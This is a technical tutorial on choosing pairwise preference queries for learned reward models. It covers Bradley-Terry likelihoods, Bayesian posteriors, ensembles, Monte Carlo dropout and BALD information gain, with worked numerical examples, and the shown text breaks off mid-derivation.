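# Choosing preference questions for a learned reward function with ensembles, dropout and information gain

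## Learning a reward function from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a function assigns to each step of the agent's behaviour. In a video game, the function can be the score, but nobody knows how to write a suitable function for most of what people want from machines. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A designer can write a rough formula for either task, but the robot will often satisfy the formula without doing what the designer wanted. The alternative is to learn the function from people's judgments. The program that collects these judgments, here called the learner, fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to predict how much a person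 values an outcome.

People could demonstrate the behavior they want, but few can steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip, even if they can recognize a good one. They could also score outcomes, but *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026), a study of school essay marking, notes that standards differ between assessors and that even a single assessor can be inconsistent. It adds that people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones. The learner therefore uses pairwise queries, in which a person sees two outcomes and says which one they prefer. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the outcomes were video clips one or two seconds long, and contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds. With language models, people compare two replies instead of two clips, and *Towards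 Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as the standard way to train reward models for them.

Each answer takes little time, but a reward model needs many of them. The contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, which took between 30 minutes and five hours. For language models, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of preference data as a bottleneck, especially in expert domains and in languages or subjects with little existing data. A thousand recorded clips make 499,500 possible pairs, far more than people will compare. In active learning, the learner chooses which pairs to ask about.

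### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn anything from an answer, the learner needs a rule that connects the hidden reward to the visible choice. Nearly everyone in this field uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, write it for two trajectories, a trajectory being the sequence of states and actions that an agent passes through:

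$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the person prefers A to B, and $R(A)$ is the return of A, the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to A's steps. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the scaled difference in returns. The same formula applies to two texts, but $R$ is then a single number for each whole response.

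Suppose trajectory A has a return of 7 and trajectory B a return of 5, with β = 1. The difference is 2, so the person prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. With β = 0.5 the probability drops to 0.73, with β = 2 it rises to 0.98, and with β = 0 it is 0.5. Researchers call β a temperature or a rationality parameter. The name "temperature" can mislead, because a higher β means less noise.

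Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed answer. In the example with β = 1, the loss is 0.13 for an answer of "A" and 2.13 for an answer of "B", so a surprising answer changes the parameters much more.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and comparisons cannot reveal the missing constant. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) fix the constant by setting the reward of one arbitrary trajectory to zero. Comparisons also cannot determine the scale of the returns separately from β. Doubling every return while halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so the learner has to fix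 either the scale or β by convention.

The formula also underestimates how often people answer wrongly when the difference is large. At β = 1 and a difference of 10, it puts the chance of a wrong answer at about one in 22,000. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 0.88 above to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead uses a separate β for each query and each feature of the outcome, because a person comparing two robot motions may attend to the speed and ignore the distance from the table.

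### What one answer can teach

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, and its unit is the bit. A pairwise query has two possible answers, so a single probability $p$ fixes the entropy, which then takes the form of the binary entropy function:

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The function peaks at h(0.5) = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin, and falls to zero at both ends, where the answer is certain. In between, h(0.88) is 0.53 bits. The function is symmetric, so h(0.05) and h(0.95) are both 0.286 bits.

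On average, an answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the reward function by more than the uncertainty about the answer beforehand. One binary answer therefore carries at most one bit, which both Bıyık and colleagues and Zhou and Biyik stress when they explain why preference learning takes so much data. Twenty noiseless answers to perfectly chosen questions could single out one reward function among about a million equally likely candidates ($2^{20}$ = 1,048,576). Real questions yield less information. If the learner can already predict the answer with 95% confidence, the expected gain is at most 0.286 bits, and more randomly drawn pairs become this predictable as the reward model improves. Bıyık and colleagues therefore expect the information per query to decline as learning goes on.

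An answer's entropy is only an upper bound on the information it gives the learner about the reward function. An answer with one bit of entropy might provide a full bit of that information, or none.

### A posterior over reward functions

A single fitted reward model gives one prediction for each query, and a prediction of 0.5 might mean "this person finds the two equally good" or "the data so far have nothing to do with this question". Telling these apart takes more than one model. The Bayesian approach is to keep every reward function that remains plausible and to give each a weight. Write θ for the parameters of the reward model and $D$ for the answers so far, where $y_i$ is the answer to query $Q_i$. The learner starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior:

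$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)\,\prod_i P(y_i \mid Q_i, \theta)}{\int p(\theta')\,\prod_i P(y_i \mid Q_i, \theta')\,d\theta'}$$

Each factor in the product is a Bradley-Terry probability. Suppose a delivery robot's owner cares either about speed or about not spilling the coffee, and the learner gives each hypothesis a weight of 0.5. The robot shows the owner a fast, sloppy run A and a slow, careful run B. Under the speed hypothesis, A's return is 2 higher than B's, and the owner picks A with probability 0.88. Under the coffee hypothesis, A's return is 1 lower, and the probability is 0.27. If the owner picks A, the weight of the speed hypothesis rises to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77. The coffee hypothesis keeps a weight of 0.23 because the owner may care about the coffee but have answered carelessly.

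The denominator is a sum of two terms when there are two hypotheses, but with a neural network it is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can evaluate. Much simpler models are also difficult. Jayasinghe and colleagues give each essay one number for its quality, but multiplying a Gaussian prior by logistic answer probabilities does not yield another Gaussian or any other distribution that is easy to sample directly. They handle this by adding auxiliary random variables that make the problem Gaussian one step at a time. Bıyık and colleagues model the reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible distribution over whole functions, and replace the intractable posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak.

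For a neural network, even a Gaussian approximation to the posterior is hard to store, because its covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters. The reward models in Zhou and Biyik's main experiments are tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units. With 17 inputs, such a network has 5,377 parameters, so the matrix has nearly 29 million entries. A reward model with a billion parameters would need $10^{18}$ entries. In practice, the learner works with a modest number of posterior samples, each a complete reward model that represents some of the reward functions that remain plausible. Ensembles and dropout are the common ways to get these samples.

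### Two reasons for not knowing the answer

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who does not speak Swahili may be as unsure whether the word means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

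The answer to a preference question can be uncertain for two reasons. Suppose a person compares two thank-you notes that differ in one comma. They have no real preference and might well answer differently next week, so even a learner with their exact reward function would predict a probability of 0.5 for each note. This uncertainty is aleatoric. Now suppose the same person compares a formal note with a chatty one, and the learner has no answers from them about tone. They have a firm preference and would always give the same answer, but half of the plausible reward models favour the formal note and half the chatty one, so the average prediction is again 0.5. This uncertainty is epistemic, and one answer removes most of it. Only the second question is worth asking, although both have a predicted entropy of one bit.

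Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This randomness is purely aleatoric and caps every predicted probability at 0.95, so each answer has at least 0.286 bits of noise, however accurately the learner models the person's preferences.

Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition fails unless it specifies which data. In Young's counterexample, a hidden bit affects labels in one region, while all the training data come from another. The same problem arises with preferences if a person has a trait that shows only when they compare medical answers, and the learner asks only about poems. A million poem questions leave the full bit of uncertainty about medical answers, while one noiseless medical question removes it. A learner that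 chooses its own questions can uncover the trait only if some of its candidate pairs depend on it, whatever selection rule it uses. In what follows, epistemic uncertainty means the part that answers to the right questions can reduce.

### The query loop

Most of the methods in this field share one procedure, which goes by the name of pool-based active learning:

1. Ask the person about a few randomly chosen pairs and fit the reward models to the answers.
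2. Take a pool of pairs that nobody has answered yet, and score each one with an acquisition rule, a formula that estimates how useful the answer would be.
3. Show the person the pair with the highest score and record the answer.
4. Refit the reward models with the new answer included, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, followed this procedure for a simulated ball that rolls through a maze. They started with five random pairs and trained for five passes over the data, then added one pair per round and trained for one more pass each time. For a simulated running robot, whose state takes 17 numbers to describe instead of the ball's four, they started with 50 pairs and added ten per round. All the pairs came from recorded trajectories, so the robot never had to move to produce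 a question. Scoring pairs takes little time compared with getting a human answer, because the computer can run many clips through the reward models in parallel. The search can also stop at any time and return the best pair found so far.

In one variation, Christiano and colleagues train the agent and the reward models at the same time, so new candidate pairs keep coming from the agent's latest behaviour. In another, called stream-based learning, candidates arrive one at a time, and the learner must ask about each one immediately or lose it. Truong's *Model-Based Preference Optimization* contrasts this with pool-based learning.

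The loop is greedy because it looks for the best next question and ignores later ones. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) note that finding the best whole set of questions is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known. They cite earlier results that the greedy choice can come close to the optimum.

### From experimental design to preference queries

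Scoring a question by its expected information is older than machine learning as a field. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's entropy to a prior over unknown parameters and used the result to design experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, applied the approach to Bayesian learning from data and derived three criteria for choosing the next measurement. MacKay also pointed out that all three assume the true function is among the hypotheses considered, which may be their main weakness.

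In the same year, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky showed in *Query by Committee* how to approximate the information in a question without computing a posterior. They train several models, the committee, on the same data and ask about an input on which the models split evenly. Their simplest example is the game of high-low, in which a teacher holds a secret number between 0 and 1 and says whether each guess is too high or too low. Most random guesses soon fall outside the interval that is still possible and give no information, so the error shrinks only as an inverse power of the number of guesses. Each guess at the midpoint gives exactly one bit, and ten of them cut the interval to 1/1,024 of its length. Questions that split the committee evenly come closer to this halving as the committee grows. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, then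 proved that the error falls exponentially whenever the information gain of a two-member committee stays above some positive bound.

People who compare essays or robot clips make mistakes, unlike the teacher in high-low. With noisy answers, a committee's average prediction can be close to 50/50 either because its members disagree or because every member gives the two answers about equal probability. Houlsby and colleagues returned to Lindley's criterion, which separates the two cases, and rearranged it to use the entropy of the answer instead of the entropy of the parameters. Scoring 10,000 candidate pairs in the original form takes 20,000 hypothetical updates of the posterior, one for each possible answer to each pair, while the rearranged form needs only the current posterior. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) and extended it to pairwise preferences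 in the same paper.

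## Getting several plausible reward models: ensembles and dropout

To compute the BALD score, the learner needs several reward models that all fit the answers so far. It can train the same network several times, with randomness in training making each model different (an ensemble), or train one network and switch off random parts of it at each prediction (dropout). Either way, the models' predictions should agree on questions that the answers have settled and differ on questions that remain open. How well they do this depends on how the models are trained.

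### Training an ensemble

Five members is a common size. Zhou and Biyik use five, as do Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, where they learn rewards for Atari games from ranked recordings of play. The procedure has four steps:

1. The learner creates several networks with the same architecture and gives each one its own random starting weights.
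2. It may also give each member its own version of the data, by leaving out some answers and counting others more than once.
3. It trains each member separately with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, on small batches of answers in an order that differs from member to member.
4. To assess a new query, it runs both options through every member and turns each member's difference in returns into a probability. Five members yield five probabilities.

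When there are few answers, the order in which ensemble members train on them hardly matters. Zhou and Biyik's ensemble members begin with eight answers and train in batches of eight, so at first every batch contains the whole dataset and only the starting weights can make the members differ. That can be enough, since Shin and colleagues found that different random starts produced a diverse set of reward functions.

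Step 2 usually uses the bootstrap, a statistical method that imitates fresh data by resampling the existing data. In the classic version, the learner draws *n* answers at random for each member from the *n* available, with repeats allowed, so each member misses about 37% of them. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used a simpler version for reward models that judge summaries. For each member, they randomly chose, with equal probability, whether each answer would count double or not at all throughout training. If a prediction rests on one careless answer, the members that never saw it will predict something else, and the spread among members reveals the weakness. But in the simpler version each member learns from only about half the answers, which hurts most when answers are scarce. Brown and colleagues instead gave each member its own random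 selection of short excerpts from the same ranked games.

### Comparing members on differences

Returning to the delivery robot, suppose five members predict the returns of the fast run A and the careful run B, with β = 1:

| Member | Return of A | Return of B | Difference | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 107 | 105 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −41 | −43 | 2 | 0.88 |
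| 4 | 12 | 13 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 60 | 61 | −1 | 0.27 |

The returns of A have a standard deviation of about 50, but nearly all of that spread is meaningless. Members 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preference and differ only by an added constant. Comparisons do not determine this constant, so its value depends on each member's random start and training. A learner that looked for the largest spread in raw returns would be selecting for these arbitrary constants. The real disagreement is between the first three members and the last two, and it appears in the differences and the probabilities.

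The learner also has to convert each member's difference into a probability before averaging. The ensemble's prediction is the mean of the five probabilities, 0.64. Averaging the differences first gives 0.8, which the logistic function turns into an overconfident 0.69. The learner can subtract a constant from a member's returns without changing its predictions, but it should not rescale the members to a common spread, because rescaling returns while β stays fixed does change the predictions.

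With trajectories, the free constant usually applies to each step. If a member gives 0.1 more reward at every step, a 50-step clip gains 5, and the gain cancels only if the other clip also has 50 steps. Brown and colleagues used their ensemble to predict the returns of whole policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. To deal with free constants, they subtracted each member's average return for one reference policy from all its other predictions. This removes a constant added to each trajectory but not one added to each step. In Beam Rider, the reference policy lasted 1,373 steps on average, while a policy that did nothing lasted 99,994 steps, until the emulator stopped the game. An extra 0.01 per step would still raise a member's corrected return for the idle policy by 986. If the training clips in each pair had equal lengths, nothing in the data would rule out this extra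 reward.

### The missing prior

Bayes' rule needs an explicit prior. An ensemble has none, and its random starting weights fill the gap only partly.

A linear reward model multiplies each feature of an outcome by a weight and adds up the results. Plain gradient descent changes the weights only along directions in which the compared options differed. If no pair so far has differed in spilled coffee, each ensemble member's coffee weight keeps its random starting value, so the members disagree about coffee, as they should. In this case the starting weights work as a prior. With the usual penalty on large weights, however, the loss has a single lowest point, so training to convergence makes all five members agree about everything, even after one answer. Neural networks have many low points and rarely train to full convergence, so their members stay different, though by an amount that nobody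 chose.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) criticises ensembles because resampling cannot create variety that the data lack. If the first 20 answers all favour the faster run, every bootstrap sample of them also favours the faster run. The paper's example is an agent that has never received a reward. Its ensemble members may all learn to predict zero everywhere, and the agent then has no reason to explore.

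Their remedy adds a second network to each member, with random weights that never change:

$$r_k(s) = f_{\theta_k}(s) + p_k(s)$$

Here $r_k(s)$ is member *k*'s prediction for state *s*, $f_{\theta_k}$ is the trained network, and $p_k$ is a fixed random network called the member's "prior function". Training adjusts $f_{\theta_k}$ until the sum fits the data. The members come to agree where there are data, because each $f_{\theta_k}$ learns to compensate for its $p_k$, but they keep differing elsewhere because nothing forces that compensation.

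For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this recipe draws exact posterior samples. The simplest case has one unknown weight θ, a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement of 2 with noise variance 1. The exact posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. To produce a sample, the recipe adds fresh noise to the measurement, giving $\tilde{y}$, draws a value $\tilde{\theta}$ from the prior, and picks the θ that minimises

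$$(\tilde{y} - \theta)^2 + (\tilde{\theta} - \theta)^2$$

The minimum is the midpoint of $\tilde{y}$ and $\tilde{\theta}$. Over many repetitions, the midpoints have mean (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, as required. If the recipe pulled every member towards 0 instead of towards its own draw from the prior, the variance would be 0.25, half the correct value. If it also left out the added noise, the variance would be zero.

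The proof does not cover neural networks or preference answers, which are binary. Osband and colleagues call the linear case a "sanity check", and their experiments concern agents that look for rare rewards. A preference learner is less exposed to the failure they describe, because a person answers every question and the data soon contain contrasts. They acknowledge that the starting weights of an ordinary ensemble already act as a prior, but object that the same weights also determine how well training goes, so a designer cannot widen the prior without disturbing the training. A separate prior function removes this conflict.

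Researchers still disagree about whether plain ensembles are Bayesian. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, write that an ensemble "in principle" samples from the true posterior, while Zhou and Biyik describe ensembles as not strictly motivated by Bayesian principles. The one-weight example supports Zhou and Biyik, because members trained on identical data with an identical penalty all learn the same weight, however wide the posterior is.

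Five samples can miss a plausible hypothesis even if they are drawn exactly from the posterior. After one answer, the hypothesis that the robot's owner cares about coffee had a weight of 0.23. Five independent draws would all favour speed with probability $0.77^5$, or 27%, and the learner would then have no reason to ask about coffee. With 100 independent draws, this risk is negligible.

### Dropout as a source of samples

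Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Normally all units are active after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching random units off during prediction. Each pattern of active and inactive units, called a mask, turns the trained network into a slightly different reward model.

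Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that these reward models are approximate posterior samples. Their argument uses variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In their family, every weight matrix $W$ is a fixed matrix $M$ with some columns set to zero at random:

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1, \dots, z_K), \qquad P(z_j = 0) = \rho$$

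Here ρ is the dropout rate and *K* is the number of units that feed into the layer. To find the best $M$, variational inference minimises

$$-\sum_i \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log P(y_i \mid Q_i, W)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\text{dropout distribution} \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The sum measures how badly the masked networks fit the answers, averaged over masks. With preferences, it is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and drawing one random mask for each answer gives an unbiased estimate of it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this term reduces approximately to weight decay, the ordinary penalty on large weights. Someone who trains a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore already doing variational inference, with a deep Gaussian process as the underlying model. Drawing samples requires no extra training, and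 the learner can run the passes with different masks in parallel.

The theory leaves practical choices open, including which layers get dropout and at what rate. Gal and Ghahramani apply dropout before every layer of weights, with rates of 0.1 or 0.2 in their regression tests. Zhou and Biyik use a rate of 0.3 and 100 masks. Shin and colleagues apply dropout only to the last layer. Brown and colleagues do the same, with a rate of 0.5 and 50 masks.

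Last-layer dropout takes much less computation, because the lower layers give the same output under every mask. The learner can run a trajectory through them once and add up the resulting features over all steps. Each new mask then takes only one multiplication of weights and features. But the masks can only reweight features that the network computes. If the lower layers have not learned features that detect spills, no mask will produce a reward model whose output depends on spills.

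### One mask for both options

A dropout mask represents one hypothesis about what the person wants, so the same mask has to score both options in a pair. Brown and colleagues draw one mask for each training pair and apply it to every frame of both trajectories. At prediction time, they likewise use each of 50 masks to define one reward function, which they apply to 100 recorded games per policy.

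With last-layer dropout, the reason is visible in the algebra. Write $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ for the summed features of the two trajectories, $w$ for the last-layer weights, and $m \odot w$ for the weights after mask $m$ has set some of them to zero. With one mask, the difference in returns is

$$(m \odot w)^\top(\Phi_A - \Phi_B)$$

so everything that A and B have in common cancels. With separate masks $m$ and $m'$, it is

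$$(m \odot w)^\top\Phi_A - (m' \odot w)^\top\Phi_B$$

and the common part stays in as noise.

Suppose 64 units contribute equally to both returns and the dropout rate is 0.5. The standard deviation of each quantity across masks is then one eighth of its mean. For returns of 7 and 5, one shared mask gives a mean difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, while separate masks give the same mean difference with a standard deviation of 1.08. If the same units raise both returns by 100, the mean difference is still 2, but the standard deviation with separate masks rises to 18.7.

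The clearest test is to compare a clip with itself. Every reward function must give a probability of 0.5, and every sample does when both copies of the clip share a dropout mask. With separate masks and a return of 7, typical samples give 0.78 or 0.22. The learner would treat this as sharp disagreement between its reward models and might choose a question that compares two identical clips.

This mistake is easy to make, because dropout normally draws a new mask for every input. That is correct in image classification, where each image is a data point, but in preference learning the data point is a pair of trajectories, so both trajectories need the same mask. Shin and colleagues pass each trajectory through the network several times to get a distribution over its return. To turn two such distributions into a distribution of differences, one has to match the passes by mask before subtracting.

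The same rule applies to the steps within a clip, but here separate masks hide real disagreement instead of creating false disagreement, as they do for the two options. If each of 50 similar steps gets its own mask, the random effects largely average out, and the spread of the clip's return falls by a factor of about seven, the square root of 50.

### Is dropout Bayesian?

If 64 units contribute equally to a predicted difference of 2, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.25 at a dropout rate of 0.5, 0.16 at a rate of 0.3, and 0.08 at a rate of 0.1. A posterior has to narrow as answers accumulate, but the number of answers isn't part of this calculation. It can affect the spread only through the weights, for example if training distributes a prediction over more units.

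Osband and colleagues turned this complaint into a lemma that copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Suppose the robot's owner chooses the fast run three times instead of once. The exact posterior weight of the speed hypothesis rises from 0.77 to 0.97, but a dropout network trained on three copies of the answer has the same spread as one trained on a single copy. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real data seldom consist of exact copies, but they consider the underlying flaw serious.

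Gal and Ghahramani's derivation gives a partial fix. In their formula, weight decay is inversely proportional to the number of data points, so it should fall to a tenth of its value when a learner goes from 10 answers to 100. The lemma assumes fixed weight decay, which many practitioners use. Following the formula makes the trained weights depend on the amount of data, but the masks still remove the same share of units. Another fix is to learn the dropout rate from the data. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but note that it doesn't guarantee anything about the remaining error or how quickly it shrinks.

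Ghahramani, one of the method's originators, later co-wrote *Variational Bayesian Dropout* (2018) with Hron and others, which discusses the pitfalls of this kind of inference and possible fixes. Zhou and Biyik cite the paper as evidence that dropout approximates the posterior poorly. Brown and colleagues, who used dropout as a baseline, conclude that it is not a principled Bayesian approximation but "appears to work sometimes in practice".

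The objection matters less for choosing questions than for safety guarantees. The learner only has to rank candidate pairs, and it can still get the order roughly right when the spread is too wide by a similar factor everywhere. It would be more damaging if the spread were small where the learner has no information.

*Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (Pop and Fulop, 2018) found signs of that fault in image classification. The learner started with 20 labelled images of handwritten digits and chose ten more per round, using one dropout network with 100 passes. It picked some digits far more often than others, especially in the early rounds. To check whether those digits were simply harder, Pop and Fulop trained the same architecture on all 60,000 training images. The favoured digits were not unusually uncertain. They also mapped the images onto a plane and found that the network was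 confident in large areas far from any training image.

Pop and Fulop attribute this to mode collapse. A posterior can have several separate peaks, or modes, such as one for people who care about speed and one for people who care about coffee. They argue that a single dropout network covers only one peak or a few neighbouring ones. This is compatible with Gal and Ghahramani's description of the dropout distribution as highly multimodal, because its many modes are all versions of one trained network with different parts missing. In the last layer, a mask can remove a weight but never reverse its sign. If training has given the speed feature a positive weight, no mask will make the network penalise that feature, but a second network trained from another random start might penalise it.

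Pop and Fulop therefore trained three dropout networks from different random starts and ran each one 100 times. On two image datasets, this combination classified more accurately than an ordinary ensemble of three, which did better than the single dropout network. They averaged only three repetitions, and classifying digits differs greatly from predicting preferences. Still, a preference learner can use the same method by replacing each ensemble member with a dropout network, provided it uses the same network and mask for both options of a pair.

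### Members that start from the same pretrained model

Developers rarely train a language reward model from random weights. They usually fine-tune a language model already trained on a huge body of text, continuing its training on a much smaller set of preference answers. An ensemble built this way loses most of the variety that random starts provide.

Gleave and Irving built each ensemble member from a copy of the same pretrained model, which had 417 million parameters in their main experiments. They replaced each copy's final layer with a new random one that outputs a single number, the reward, and then fine-tuned the entire network on that member's double-or-nothing version of the answers. The members therefore started out differing only in their final layers and their training data. If the pretrained model represents two summaries in almost the same way, every member starts by giving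 them almost the same reward, whatever its final layer.

In Gleave and Irving's tests, the spread among ensemble members was only weakly related to the actual errors. They suspect that the members were too similar. This is consistent with the results of Shin and colleagues, whose small networks were trained from scratch and were diverse without any resampling. But the two studies also differ in task, data and network size, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

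If the conjecture is right, two ways of reducing the number of answers needed conflict. Fine-tuning needs few answers because each ensemble member stays close to the pretrained model, but this also makes the members alike. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller language models separately, or building uncertainty into pretraining, for example with dropout. Separate pretraining would be expensive because it repeats the step that developers want to do only once.

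### Other samplers

Several other methods produce posterior samples without training a whole ensemble. The Laplace approximation trains one network, measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, and draws samples from a Gaussian that is wider in directions where the loss is flatter. Last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo freezes all but the final layer, then takes a random walk that visits each setting of the final-layer weights roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, represents the posterior as a Gaussian over 200 directions in weight space, extracted from 200 snapshots of an initial training run. It updates this Gaussian after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. For large language models, Samplawski and colleagues describe ensembles of low-rank adapters,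 which leave the pretrained weights frozen and learn a small correction to each chosen weight matrix.

All these methods are restrictive in some way. The Laplace approximation and the Kalman filter produce a single Gaussian peak, so they cannot represent speed and coffee as separate hypotheses with no probability in between. Last-layer sampling can represent several peaks but, like last-layer dropout, depends on the features computed by the earlier layers. Adapters share a frozen base, so Gleave and Irving's worry that ensemble members are too similar applies to them too.

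### What the samples cost

| Method | Training | Storage | Reward models obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | every member | every member | one per member, often 5 |
| Dropout | one network | one network | one per mask, often 50 to 100 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | every member | every member | members times masks, 300 for Pop and Fulop |
| Laplace approximation | one network, then its curvature | one network and its curvature | any number |
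| Last-layer Markov chain | one network, then a random walk | one network and a final layer per sample | thousands |
| Filter over 200 directions | one initial run, then a small update per answer | one network, 200 directions and a 200 × 200 matrix | any number |
| Adapter ensemble | every adapter | one base model and every adapter | one per adapter |

In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, ensembles and dropout networks retrain on all the data after each answer, so 60 questions require 300 training runs for a five-member ensemble and 60 for one dropout network. The filter uses only the newest answer and took about 12 minutes for the 60 questions, roughly a fifth of the ensemble's time. The Laplace approximation took nearly six hours, and last-layer sampling took 13 hours because it had to run a new random walk after every answer. Last-layer sampling was much faster for Brown and colleagues, who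 drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, because they fixed the features in advance and ran only one walk over an unchanging set of 66 comparisons.

Storage matters much more for language models than for small control networks. Five reward models with a billion parameters each take five times the memory of one, whereas dropout needs no extra memory. An adapter is much smaller than the weights it modifies. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The filter's matrix is only 200 × 200, but each of the 200 directions is as long as the full list of network weights, so for a billion parameters the directions alone would contain 200 billion numbers. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models of that size.

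Scoring the candidates can also take a lot of computation, since 100 full passes with dropout take 20 times as much as one pass through each of five ensemble members. The learner can avoid most of this work by drawing 100 masks once and using the same ones for every clip. A thousand clips then need 100,000 passes, and the learner can compare all 499,500 pairs by subtracting stored returns. With new masks for every pair, it would need nearly 100 million passes.

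## Splitting the uncertainty about an answer into noise and information

An ensemble of five members gives five probabilities for every candidate query. BALD uses them to estimate how much the learner would learn from the answer. It starts from Lindley's criterion, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters.

### From the parameters to the answer

Write $H(\theta \mid D)$ for the entropy of the posterior, which measures the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. If the learner asks query $Q$ and hears answer $y$, the entropy becomes $H(\theta \mid y, Q, D)$. The answer is still unknown when the learner chooses the query, so it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its predicted probability. The information gain is the expected fall in entropy:

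$$I(\theta; y \mid Q, D) = H(\theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid y, Q, D)\big]$$

For the delivery robot, the speed and coffee hypotheses start with a weight of 0.5 each, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The owner picks the fast run with probability 0.88 under the speed hypothesis and 0.27 under the coffee hypothesis, which averages to 0.575. If the owner picks the fast run, the weights become 0.77 and 0.23, and 0.785 bits of uncertainty remain. If the owner picks the careful run, the weight of the speed hypothesis drops to 0.14, and 0.585 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.700 bits, so the question is expected to provide 0.300 bits of information.

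A single answer can raise the entropy, because the entropy has to fall only on average over the possible answers. If the owner picks the fast run, then sees the same pair again and picks the careful run, the second answer contradicts the first and the entropy rises from 0.785 to 0.932 bits. Before the second answer, repeating the question still had an expected gain of 0.230 bits, provided the owner's mistakes are independent from one answer to the next.

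Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, a study of robots that learn what their users want, derive the rearrangement step by step. Entropy is an average of negative logarithms, so the expected fall is the average of a log ratio. Bayes' rule then swaps the parameters for the answer:

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid y, Q, D)}{p(\theta \mid D)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid Q, \theta)}{P(y \mid Q, D)}\right]$$

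The two ratios are equal for every answer and every reward function. When the owner picks the fast run, the weight of the speed hypothesis grows from 0.5 to 0.766, a factor of 1.53. The speed hypothesis gave that answer a probability of 0.881 and the average prediction was 0.575, which is also a factor of 1.53. Splitting the second logarithm into two terms gives

$$I = \underbrace{H(y \mid Q, D)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid Q, \theta)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}}$$

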